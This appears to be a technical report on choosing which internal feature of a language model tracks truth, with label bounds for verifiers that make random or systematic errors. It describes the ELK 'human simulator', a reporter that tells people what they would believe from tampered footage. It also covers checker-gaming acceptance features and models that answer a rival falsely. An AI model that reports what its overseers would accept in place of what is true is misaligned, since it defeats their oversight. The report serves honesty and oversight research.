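# Random and systematic verifier errors when choosing which internal feature of a model tracks truth

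## Candidate truth features and the verifier that labels them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it reads a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some researchers search these for a quantity that separates true statements from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and that training for high human ratings can produce errors the raters miss. Using the model's activations instead of relying on its output might avoid both problems.

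Such a search can turn up several quantities that all behave like a judgement of truth. The obvious way to choose between them is to compare each one with a set of known answers. These answers come from a source such as a person, a proof checker, a test suite or another model, and every such source makes some mistakes. How much harm the mistakes do depends partly on how many there are, but often more on which answers they affect.

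### Probes and contrast-consistent search

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns a piece of text into vectors of d numbers. In GPT-J, an openly released model from 2021, d is 4,096. The vector at a chosen layer and position, after the model has read text x, is written φ(x). A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in φ(x), adds a constant, and converts the result, θ·φ(x) + b, into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights θ define a direction in the d-dimensional space, and the probe's output depends only on how far φ(x) lies along that direction.

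Anyone with labelled statements can fit θ in the usual way. The fitted probe then inherits whatever the labellers got wrong, which is why Burns and colleagues wanted a method with no labels in it. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies instead on a point of logic, that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Take a yes/no question such as "Is 22+59=237?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (call this text x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). The two texts form a contrast pair. They differ in their last word, and they also differ in that one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts from each activation the average over all texts with the same ending. A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and an optimiser adjusts θ and b to make this loss small on average over the pairs:

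(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also makes this term zero, so the second term, the confidence term, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The loss is 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 when the probe gives 0.9 to both a statement and its negation.

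CCS answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checking whether the result exceeds 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which side means "true", so a probe that calls every true text false and every false text true can score equally well on it. Burns and colleagues chose whichever orientation scored better on the test answers, which used one bit of label information. Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and calibrating their outputs, and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. The method needs a model that can evaluate the truth of its input and does so while reading, and Burns and colleagues could not say precisely when both conditions hold.

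Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss, which was hoped to admit few features other than truth. Let h(q) be any such property coded as 1 or 0, such as whether question q mentions an animal. Suppose a probe outputs h(q) on x⁺ and 1 − h(q) on x⁻. The two outputs add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has zero loss, although it only reports whether each question mentions an animal.

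This is an existence proof, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged its limits. A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, and a given model's activations may have no direction that carries h. But the theorem does show that a low loss is no reason to think CCS has found truth. If CCS does find truth, it must be because truth is easy to find in the activations, and something else might be easier. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, partly explain which feature CCS finds. Confident outputs require activations that spread widely along the chosen direction, so the confidence term pulls CCS towards directions of high variance. That helps when truth is the main thing that differs within each pair. On datasets that fail to isolate a single contrast, Schouten and Bloem found that CCS does not reliably arrive at an accurate probe. In stress tests by Farquhar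 and colleagues, it sometimes picked up the opinion of a character mentioned in the text.

It is safer, then, to call the result of such a search a *candidate feature*. This is a quantity read from the activations, usually along one direction, that sorts statements into true and false and might track truth. The *truth feature* is the candidate that sorts them correctly.

### How many candidates are there?

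Burns proposed in 2022 that "GPT-n", an imagined later model that knows more about the world than people do, would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, because only a few are useful for predicting text. It is useful to represent whether a statement is true and whether a human would call it true, but representing whether Bill Gates would call it true is of little use unless the prompt mentions him. A search could therefore list the candidates by finding one, then another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. The list would include the model's own belief about whether the input is true.

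What remains is to say which entry that is, and picking one of K possibilities takes log₂ K bits of information. Burns guessed that 1 to 3 bits would remain, which means between two and eight candidates, and thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different. Burns hoped to supply those bits without labels, by using ways in which the features ought to behave differently. Labels are the more direct route. (A model's belief can of course be mistaken, and then it parts company with the truth. It is simplest to begin with a truth feature that makes no errors.)

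Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, doubted that the list would be so short. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering, the second direction reached 91% accuracy, compared with 92% for the first, and average accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds. Combinations of these directions were often good candidates too. Roger concluded that singling out the right one takes at least 20 bits, since including or leaving out each of twenty directions already gives about a million combinations.

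Burns replied that we should count only *functionally* different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a thousand-dimensional space, a great many differently tilted planes fit between the clusters, and all of them sort the statements the same way. Counting this way seems right when choosing features by labels, because labels can't distinguish two features that classify every item the same way, and there is no need to distinguish them. But Roger's accuracies don't determine how many functionally different features there are, since two probes that are each 91% accurate might agree on every item or disagree on as many as 18% of them.

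Some critics also argue that there could be a very large number of functionally different candidates. Suppose a model stores d separate facts, each along its own axis, with +1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. Any direction whose entries are all +1 or −1 then gives opposite labels to every fact and its negation, and with suitable scaling it does so with high confidence. There are 2^d such directions, and each labels a different combination of facts as true. Ten facts give 1,024 candidates, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real models probably don't store facts this way, but they may well store them in groups, such as the claims one political party accepts and the other rejects. Truth would then be one of many combinations of groups. These critics consider a few thousand candidates an optimistic estimate. A network with a fixed number of parameters can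 compute only so many distinct things, but this need not limit the number of candidates, because CCS looks for any direction with a low loss, whether or not the model computes anything separate along it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave another reason to expect many candidate truth features. They argued that a very capable model will probably simulate other agents and represent what those agents know much as it represents its own knowledge. It could represent a great many agents through superposition, which packs more features into a space than it has dimensions. They acknowledged that they had no solid empirical evidence for this. Their most troublesome case is a simulated agent that shares nearly all of the model's knowledge but is wrong about the point in question.

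The number of candidate features may matter less than the debate about it suggests. Telling eight candidates apart takes 3 bits and telling 4,096 apart takes 12, so thousands would be manageable, but 2³⁰⁰ would not. A feature that departs from the truth only on questions nobody can reliably answer is dangerous even if it and the true feature are the only two candidates.

### The human simulator

The best-known rival of that kind predates CCS and comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan by looking at the forecast footage. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks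 just as good. The prediction model must register the tampering somehow, or it could not forecast the footage correctly. They therefore propose adding a "reporter", a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions about what is really going on.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* translates the model's own picture of events into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and answers with that. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, someone has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera to show it in place. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes and the direct translator answers no.

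People train the reporter on scenes that they understand. If they label all of those scenes correctly, the two reporters give identical answers in training, so the data favour neither. If they make even one mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and fits the data better. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this second case aside, because they thought the error rate could plausibly be made low enough to leave no errors in the training set, and they found the error-free problem hard enough. They also noted that their worry applies to methods that skip the reporter and inspect the network directly. A researcher who looks for the neuron that means "there is a diamond" might find the one that means "a human thinks there is a diamond".

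The same problem arises when the labeller is not human. With a test suite, the rival feature is "this program passes these tests", and with a judging model it is "the judge would approve of this". This report uses *acceptance feature* for any candidate whose verdicts match what the labeller accepts, including some or all of its mistakes. There is some reason to expect models to contain such features. A common way to improve a model's reasoning is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program or another model checks the answer. This training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model could score well by tracking acceptance. Whether a given model does represent acceptance has to be tested.

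### Verifiers and their labels

A *verifier* is anything that supplies true/false labels, such as a proof checker, a test suite, an answer checker, a judging model or a person. A *trusted label* is a label from a verifier that someone treats as reliable enough to choose between candidates, though the label may still be wrong.

Labels are easy to get for questions like "Are cats mammals?", but even a thousand of them will not separate "this is true" from "people say this is true", because both features give the same answer every time. The two features give different answers on questions that people get wrong or cannot answer. Human evaluators cannot produce reliable training data for those questions, as Christiano and colleagues observed of the complicated vault scenes.

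Machine-checkable questions can supply labels where human opinion fails, because a machine can easily settle questions that people may find hard. The sum 22+59 is 81 regardless of what anyone believes, and a calculator will reject 237. A proof checker can check each line of a long formal proof that most readers may be unable to follow.

The verifier can also be wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) contrast the verifier people use with a hypothetical ground-truth verifier that is always right. Running the ground-truth verifier often takes too many resources or is technically impossible, so developers substitute a less demanding one, such as a small judging model or a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it). A *false positive* occurs when the substitute accepts something false, and a *false negative* when it rejects something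 true.

Egashira and colleagues then divide errors by what they depend on. They study reinforcement learning, where a verifier receives a question and a model's answer, but the division applies to any labelled item. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the item is true. The standard example is flipping each label with a fixed probability of 20%. The probability may differ between true and false items. For example, a verifier's errors are still random if it wrongly accepts each false item with probability 10% and wrongly rejects each true item with probability 30%. When the two rates are equal, the error is *symmetric*.

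An error is *systematic* if it depends on some other property of the item, so that a feature can predict it. For example, Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that accept any answer containing a certain keyword, and others that accept a wrong number if it is close to the right one. A systematic error doesn't have to occur every time. A verifier that accepts half of all near misses and no other wrong answers also has one.

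An overall error rate does not show whether a verifier's errors are random or systematic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 wrong answers are near misses. One verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability 10%. Another accepts every near miss and rejects the other 900. Both have a false positive rate of about 10%. A feature for "approximately right" predicts all of the second verifier's mistakes, but no property of the answers predicts which ones the first verifier will accept.

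### The choice in symbols

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the items, each a statement or a question with a proposed answer. The true label tᵢ is 1 if xᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The verifier's label vᵢ is 1 if the verifier accepts xᵢ and 0 if it rejects it. A search has returned K candidate features f₁, …, f_K, and fₖ(xᵢ) is the verdict, again 1 or 0, that candidate k gives on item i. Whoever has to choose sees the verdicts and the vᵢ but not the tᵢ. In this notation the verifier's errors are random when

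P(vᵢ ≠ tᵢ | xᵢ, tᵢ) = P(vᵢ ≠ tᵢ | tᵢ),

which means that once the true label is fixed, knowing the item itself does not change the chance of an error.

The *agreement score* of a candidate is the share of labelled items on which it gives the same verdict as the verifier:

Aₖ = (number of items i with fₖ(xᵢ) = vᵢ) / n.

The simplest rule picks the candidate with the highest score. If the search doesn't determine which side of a candidate means "true", as in CCS, the list can also include the reversed version as a separate candidate, with a score of 1 − Aₖ. Doing this for every candidate doubles K, so specifying the choice takes one more bit.

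The table below applies the rule to five sums and a verifier that accepts any answer within 1% of the correct one. The three candidates are the truth feature, a feature for "approximately right", and a feature for whether the proposed answer contains a decimal point.

| Item | True label t | Verifier label v | Truth feature | "Approximately right" | "Has a decimal point" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
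| 22 + 59 = 81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 22 + 59 = 237 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 + 30 = 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement score | | | 4/5 | 5/5 | 3/5 |

The labels dispose of the decimal-point feature, but the last sum, where the verifier errs, puts "approximately right" ahead of the truth feature.

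## Which questions to label

In the table of five sums, the truth feature and the "approximately right" feature gave the same verdict on the first four items. Those labels added equally to both agreement scores, and the gap between 4/5 and 5/5 came entirely from the last sum. This holds for any two candidates f and g. Call the items on which they give different verdicts their *disagreement set*. Outside this set, a label matches both candidates or neither. Inside it, a label matches exactly one of them, since there are only two possible verdicts. If n_f of the labels in the disagreement set match f and n_g match g, then

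A_f − A_g = (n_f − n_g) / n.

Labels outside the disagreement set therefore do not affect the choice between f and g, whether or not they are correct. A researcher can find the set without any labels by running the language model over a pool of unlabelled statements and keeping those that f and g classify differently.

### What random labels cost

If the disagreement set makes up a share d of the pool, someone who labels items at random needs 1/d labels on average for each one that helps, while someone who labels only items from the disagreement set needs one. If d is 3%, random labeling takes about 33 labels on average, but the number varies widely. The chance that 33 random labels include no helpful one is 0.97³³, or 37%, and it takes 99 labels to bring that chance below 5%.

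A small d also limits how much accuracy a wrong choice can lose on the pool, because two candidates that differ on 3% of it cannot differ in accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. But the pool may not resemble the questions that matter. For the human simulator and the direct translator, d is zero in any pool of scenes that people understand and label correctly, so telling them apart requires a pool that includes other scenes.

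*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) contains an extreme case of this for probes fitted with labels. Its models mostly answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. In the ally trials, the labels for "what is true" and "what the model answers" are identical, so fitting a truth probe on them is the same computation as fitting an answer probe. The resulting probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When the fitting data included trials on which the two sets of labels differed, AUROC rose to 1.000 in all three training runs.

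### Diversify and Disambiguate

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method based on labelling examples where candidate classifiers disagree. Its running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background both get all of these right. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would show which classifier to keep.

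DivDis starts from labelled *source* data, such as those photographs, and unlabelled *target* data, which include some cows in deserts. It trains one neural network with N output layers, called heads, and each head is a candidate. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

1. the usual classification loss of each head on the source data, so that every head fits the known labels;
2. the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the target data, which is zero when one head's prediction is no help in guessing the other's;
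3. an optional penalty that stops a head from giving nearly all the target items the same label.

Training heads to be independent is better than rewarding them for contradicting each other. A head that outputs the exact opposite of another on the target data relies on the same feature of the image, and its mutual information with the other head is as high as if the two always agreed. Two independent heads that each answer "cow" half the time disagree on half of the items, so training for independence pushes d towards 50%. Someone who searches the activations of a finished language model can't control d this way.

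The next stage can be applied to candidates from any search. DivDis scores each target item x by the total distance between the heads' outputs,

Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, summed over pairs of heads,

and asks for labels on the m items with the highest scores. It then keeps the head with the best accuracy on those m items. By default there are 2 heads and 16 labels.

Lee and colleagues tested this on data where a misleading feature predicted the source labels perfectly. In one dataset, pictures of waterbirds always had water behind them and pictures of landbirds always had land. On the worst combination of bird and background in the test data, ordinary training got 7.0% right and DivDis got 82.4%. With 4 target labels, DivDis beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. DivDis can use fewer labels because it needs them only to pick one of two heads, while fine-tuning must learn from its labels how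 to recognise the right feature.

Another dataset joined an image of a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. One actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random labelling worked with 32 labels. Only a small part of that difference comes from the roughly 1/d random labels needed to reach an item on which the heads disagree. Digits and vehicles were uncorrelated in the target data, so two accurate heads would disagree on about half the items and 1/d would be about 2. The rest of the difference probably comes from the heads' own mistakes. DivDis was just over 75% accurate on this task, so a random item from the disagreement set could easily favour the worse head, whereas active labelling picks the top-ranked item, on which both heads are confident.

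Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later examined the training stage in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* by assuming that the choice of head was always perfect. They varied how often the misleading feature agreed with the truth on the unlabelled data, which amounts to varying 1 − d. DivDis did best when the two agreed half the time, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other settings. Training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. They also point out that no method of choosing can help if the right candidate is not on the list. This also applies to a search for truth features.

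### A bound on the number of labels

Lee and colleagues also proved how many random labels are enough. Let the N heads have error rates l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … ≤ l_N on the target data, and let Δ = l₂ − l₁ be the gap between the best two. Then the head with the fewest errors on m randomly drawn, correctly labelled items is the best head with probability at least 1 − δ if

m = 2(ln 2N + ln(1/δ)) / Δ².

The proof is short. Write l̂ᵢ for the error rate of head i on the m labelled items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, limits how often l̂ᵢ strays far from lᵢ:

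P(|l̂ᵢ − lᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Set ε = Δ/2, which makes the right-hand side 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). The probability that at least one of the N estimates is off by Δ/2 or more is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities, 2N exp(−mΔ²/2). If none of them is, then for every other head i

l̂₁ < l₁ + Δ/2 = l₂ − Δ/2 ≤ lᵢ − Δ/2 < l̂ᵢ,

and the best head has the lowest measured error. Setting 2N exp(−mΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

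For two candidate heads, a gap of 10 percentage points and δ = 5%, the bound is 877 labels. With 1,024 candidates it rises only to 2,125, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The gap matters far more, since halving it quadruples the bound.

The bound can be very loose. If the truth feature makes no errors and its one rival disagrees with it on 3% of items, then Δ is 3% and the bound is 9,738 labels. But 99 random labels have a 95% chance of including an item on which the two features disagree, and one such item is enough to tell which is the truth feature. The bound is larger because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest fluctuations an error rate could have, even though the truth feature's measured error here is always zero. The proof also treats each head's fluctuations separately.

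We can tighten the bound for two candidates by drawing items at random from only the disagreement set. Suppose the better candidate is right on a share p of that set. The other is right on the remaining 1 − p, so the accuracy gap is 2p − 1 inside the set and Δ = d(2p − 1) over the whole pool. Sampling this way therefore multiplies the bound by d². With d = 30% and p = 2/3, it falls from 877 labels to 79. This bound does not cover DivDis's default ranking, because the m highest-scoring items are not a random draw.

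The bound and the experiments both assume that every label is correct. Random label errors shrink the observed gap, which raises m. Labeling questions from the disagreement set can do harm if the verifier's mistakes are concentrated there.

### Halving the field

With more than two candidates, the best item to label is one that splits them evenly. The table shows eight candidates and three items, and f₆ is the truth feature.

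| Item | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ | f₇ | f₈ | Correct label | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f₅, f₆, f₇, f₈ |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | f₅, f₆ |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | f₆ |

Each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, so finding the right one among K takes about log₂ K labels. No method can guarantee finding it with fewer, because m yes/no labels have only 2^m possible outcomes and each candidate must correspond to a different one.

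However, the pool has to contain such items. If each item instead separates only one candidate from the other seven, a label that goes against that candidate removes only that one, and the choice may take seven labels. For 4,096 candidates, the choice takes 12 labels with items that split the candidates evenly and as many as 4,095 with items that separate only one.

The DivDis score already favours even splits. If k of K candidates classify an item as true, and all verdicts are 0 or 1, then k(K − k) pairs disagree. With eight candidates, a four–four split gives 16 disagreeing pairs and a one–seven split gives 7. But DivDis ranks the items only once, so its top three might all divide f₁–f₄ from f₅–f₈, and four candidates would then remain after all three labels. It is better to recompute the ranking after each label, using only the remaining candidates.

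### Disagreement-based active learning

Active learning is the study of how a learner should choose its own questions. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) traces general-purpose methods of this kind to CAL, a 1994 algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. CAL goes through the pool one item at a time and asks for a label only if two classifiers that fit all the earlier labels disagree on the new item. It therefore skips items whose label it can already infer, but it doesn't look for especially informative ones. Later methods also consider how much the classifiers disagree, as the halving rule does.

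Much of the theory uses the *disagreement coefficient*, which compares the share of items on which at least one near rival of the best candidate contradicts it with how far those rivals are from it. In the notation of Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, it is the largest value over all r > 0 of

P(x ∈ DIS(h*, r)) / r,

where h* is the best candidate and DIS(h*, r) contains every item on which h* is contradicted by some candidate that differs from it on at most a share r of items. Suppose seven rivals each depart from the truth on 3% of items. If these are seven separate sets of items, the coefficient is 21%/3% = 7, and the learner must deal with the rivals one at a time. If all seven depart on the same items, it is 1, and a single correct label disposes of them all.

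Active learning does not always save labels. Hanneke notes that for many problems its worst case is no better than random labelling. Sometimes this is because the pool lacks useful items. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studied learners that look for a plane separating two classes, which is also how a candidate feature read along one direction sorts activations. For some distributions, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels even with an unlimited pool, while a learner that can make up its own items needs only about log(1/ε). People can write new statements on which two features might disagree, but they can't produce every activation vector they might want.

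Beygelzimer and colleagues object to striking out candidates for two practical reasons. One mishap can permanently remove the best candidate, and labels collected only where one set of candidates disagrees are a biased sample for judging a candidate found later. They instead give every item some chance P of being labelled and count each labelled item 1/P times, so a labelled item that had a 2% chance counts as fifty. The estimated error rates are then correct on average for any candidate, including new ones.

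### Recent methods for choosing with few labels

Choosing among existing candidates is a different task from fitting a new probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from 1 to 10 positive examples. The probes performed better on average with many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) than with equal numbers of positives and negatives. A probe trained on a few positives may therefore still use hundreds of labels.

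Methods for choosing between whole models are closer to the problem here, and they carry over because most need only the candidates' answers. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) label the question on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar answers, update each model's odds of being best, and repeat. Across 23 datasets and 156 models, this found the best model with up to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative method.

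In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) keep all the candidates and weight them. The candidates are 100 heads on a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. Each error on a labelled example multiplies a head's weight by 1/e, about 0.37. On a standard test, the original two-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%, and the weighted heads scored 86.5% after one label per category of data, 88.5% after five and 89.7% after ten. Weighting did not help on four datasets with other kinds of shift, perhaps because no mixture of the heads behaved correctly.

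*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method that pools all the candidate models' predictions into a consensus label for each item and uses these labels to form a first estimate of each model's errors. It then selects the item whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. In over half of 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. On four tasks, it did worse over the first 100 labels than labelling items chosen at random. In the two worst cases, Kay and colleagues found that one class was much more common than CODA estimated and that some of the models were heavily biased towards one class.

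The candidates' consensus would be a risky starting point for choosing a truth feature. If five of eight candidates reproduce the same human misconception, the consensus label is that misconception, and the truth feature starts at a disadvantage on the items that should distinguish it from the others.

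## How many labels random errors require

Suppose a verifier flips each label with the same probability η, whatever the item. A candidate that is wrong on a share e of the items then contradicts the verifier in two situations: the candidate is wrong and the label is right, or the candidate is right and the label is wrong. The expected share of contradictions is

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

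With η = 20%, the truth feature contradicts 20% of the labels, a candidate with a true error rate of 10% contradicts 26%, and one at chance contradicts 50%. Random errors shrink the gap in contradiction rate between any two candidates by the factor 1 − 2η, here 0.6, but the candidates stay in the same order as long as η is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the truth feature ranks last.

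This calculation goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their running example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller. Now and then the official overlooks a smuggler's stash, or arrests an innocent traveller in whose luggage someone else has hidden contraband. Angluin and Laird proved that the official can still simply pick the rule that contradicts the fewest search results. With N rules to choose from, the chosen rule has a true error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

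m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

searches. For η = 0 this is the bound that Lee and colleagues later proved for DivDis, with ε in place of the gap Δ. A flip rate of 20% multiplies it by 1/0.36, or about 2.8, so the 877 labels for two candidates with a gap of 10 percentage points become 2,435.

The official does not need to know η in advance. The correct rule contradicts a share η of the results and every other rule contradicts more, so the lowest measured error is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird first guess that η is below 1/4, then raise the guess to 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with more searches each time, until the lowest measured error is clearly below the guess. For candidate features, a best agreement score of 80% would suggest η is about 20%, if the truth feature is on the list and the errors are random.

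Angluin and Laird show why the second condition matters with an example of two items, a and b, both of them true. Item a makes up 10% of the draws and gets a wrong label 60% of the time, while b makes up 90% and gets a wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule contradicts 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that calls only b true contradicts 47.2%. Choosing the rule that contradicts the fewest labels therefore rejects the correct one, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

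### Two candidates

The general bound is far too pessimistic for choosing between the truth feature and one rival on their disagreement set, where the rival is always wrong. Give each label there a score of +1 if it matches the truth feature and −1 if it matches the rival. The average score is (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. The truth feature fails to win only if the n scores add up to zero or less, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that:

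P(sum ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−n(1 − 2η)²/2).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − 2η)².

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, derive a tighter bound from Cramér's theorem, a result about how quickly the probability of a large deviation falls as the sample grows. If each score is +1 with probability x, −1 with probability y and 0 with probability z, then

P(sum ≤ 0) ≤ (2√(xy) + z)ⁿ.

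On the disagreement set there are no zeros, so this is (2√(η(1 − η)))ⁿ. For two candidates, we can also sum the binomial probabilities directly instead of using the bounds. The table compares all three methods for δ = 5%.

| Flip rate η | Hoeffding | Cramér | Exact binomial count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 17 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.30 | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 147 | 67 |
| 0.45 | 600 | 597 | 269 |

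(The exact counts are all odd because an even number of labels can end in a tie, and settling ties with a coin makes the last label worthless. At η = 0.3, fifteen labels miss the 5% target by about a thousandth of a percentage point.)

Hoeffding's inequality is loosest for reliable verifiers. At η = 0 it gives 6 labels, when one is enough. Near η = 0.5 the two bounds are almost equal, but both are still more than twice the exact count. The number of matches is then close to normally distributed, and a normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so the exact count is about 1.645²/(1 − 2η)², or 2.7/(1 − 2η)². Hoeffding gives 6.0/(1 − 2η)². Both are proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², so a verifier that is right 55% of the time requires about four times as many labels as one that is right 60% of the time, whichever method we use.

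These numbers assume that the truth feature has no errors. If the better candidate is right on only a share p of the disagreement set, the average score falls to (2p − 1)(1 − 2η). For example, if it is right on two thirds of the set and 20% of the labels are wrong, the average score is 0.2, the same as for an error-free feature with η = 0.4. The exact number of labels required then rises from 7 to 67.

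Labelling items at random from the whole pool requires more labels, though far fewer than the formula with ε² suggests. Suppose the truth feature and its rival disagree on 3% of the pool and η is 20%. Angluin and Laird's formula gives 27,050 labels. In the Cramér bound, 97% of the scores are now zero, and 498 labels are enough, compared with 99 if the labels have no errors. Angluin and Laird report that Laird had found a better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². This is because finding an item on which the features disagree takes about 1/0.03 random draws, and the number of such items needed does not depend on how rare they are.

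### More candidates

With K candidates, the truth feature has K − 1 rivals. The chance that at least one of them catches up is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is enough to hold each to δ/(K − 1):

n = 2 ln((K − 1)/δ) / (1 − 2η)².

For 1,024 candidates, η = 20% and δ = 5%, this gives 56 labels for each pair of the truth feature and a rival, compared with 17 when there is only one rival. The exact count is 35, compared with 7. (Each rival may win with probability at most 0.05/1,023, or about 0.0049%. The chance of a wrong majority is about 0.0055% with 33 labels and 0.0034% with 35.)

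The total number of labels depends on how much the disagreement sets overlap. If each of the 1,023 rivals disagrees with the truth feature on a separate set of items, 56 labels per set makes 57,288 in total. If each rival instead disagrees on a random half of the items, each label helps test about half the rivals, and the Cramér bound gives a total of 95 labels. With error-free labels, this second case would require 15.

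Discarding half the candidates after every label is not safe here. With 1,024 candidates, it requires ten correct labels in a row, which happens only 11% of the time at η = 20%. It is better to weight the candidates, as Lee, Williams and colleagues do. Each label that contradicts a candidate should multiply that candidate's weight by η/(1 − η) relative to a candidate that matches the label. Their factor of 1/e is therefore equivalent to assuming that η is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

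Choosing from a short list of candidates greatly reduces the number of noisy labels needed. For an unlimited family of rules, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises Laird's result: picking the rule that contradicts the fewest labels takes on the order of D/(ε(½ − η)²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. D is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of items that rules in the family can label in every possible way. Linear probes on GPT-J's 4,096 numbers have D = 4,097. Choosing from 4,096 finished candidates replaces D with the natural logarithm of 4,096, about 8.

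### Stopping early

The counts so far assume that n, the number of labels, is fixed before any are collected. But if the first five labels all match the same candidate, there may be little reason to collect two more. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives a rule for deciding when to stop.

Let f and g be the two candidates, one of which is the truth feature. A label that matches f is (1 − η)/η times as probable if f is the truth feature as it is if g is. A label that matches g has the opposite effect. After n_f matches for f and n_g for g, the evidence therefore favours f by a factor of

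((1 − η)/η)^(n_f − n_g).

Only the lead n_f − n_g matters, so a score of 3–0 is exactly as convincing as 53–50. Wald's test stops when the factor reaches (1 − δ)/δ in either direction, which is 19 for δ = 5%. At η = 20%, each label multiplies or divides the factor by 4. A lead of two gives a factor of only 16, so the test stops at a lead of three, which gives 64.

| Flip rate η | Lead at which to stop | Chance of choosing wrongly | Average number of labels | Fixed number for δ = 5% |
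|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 7 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 17 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 3.8% | 37 | 67 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 4.7% | 136 | 269 |

The chance of a wrong choice is below 5% in every row because a lead has to be a whole number. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average.

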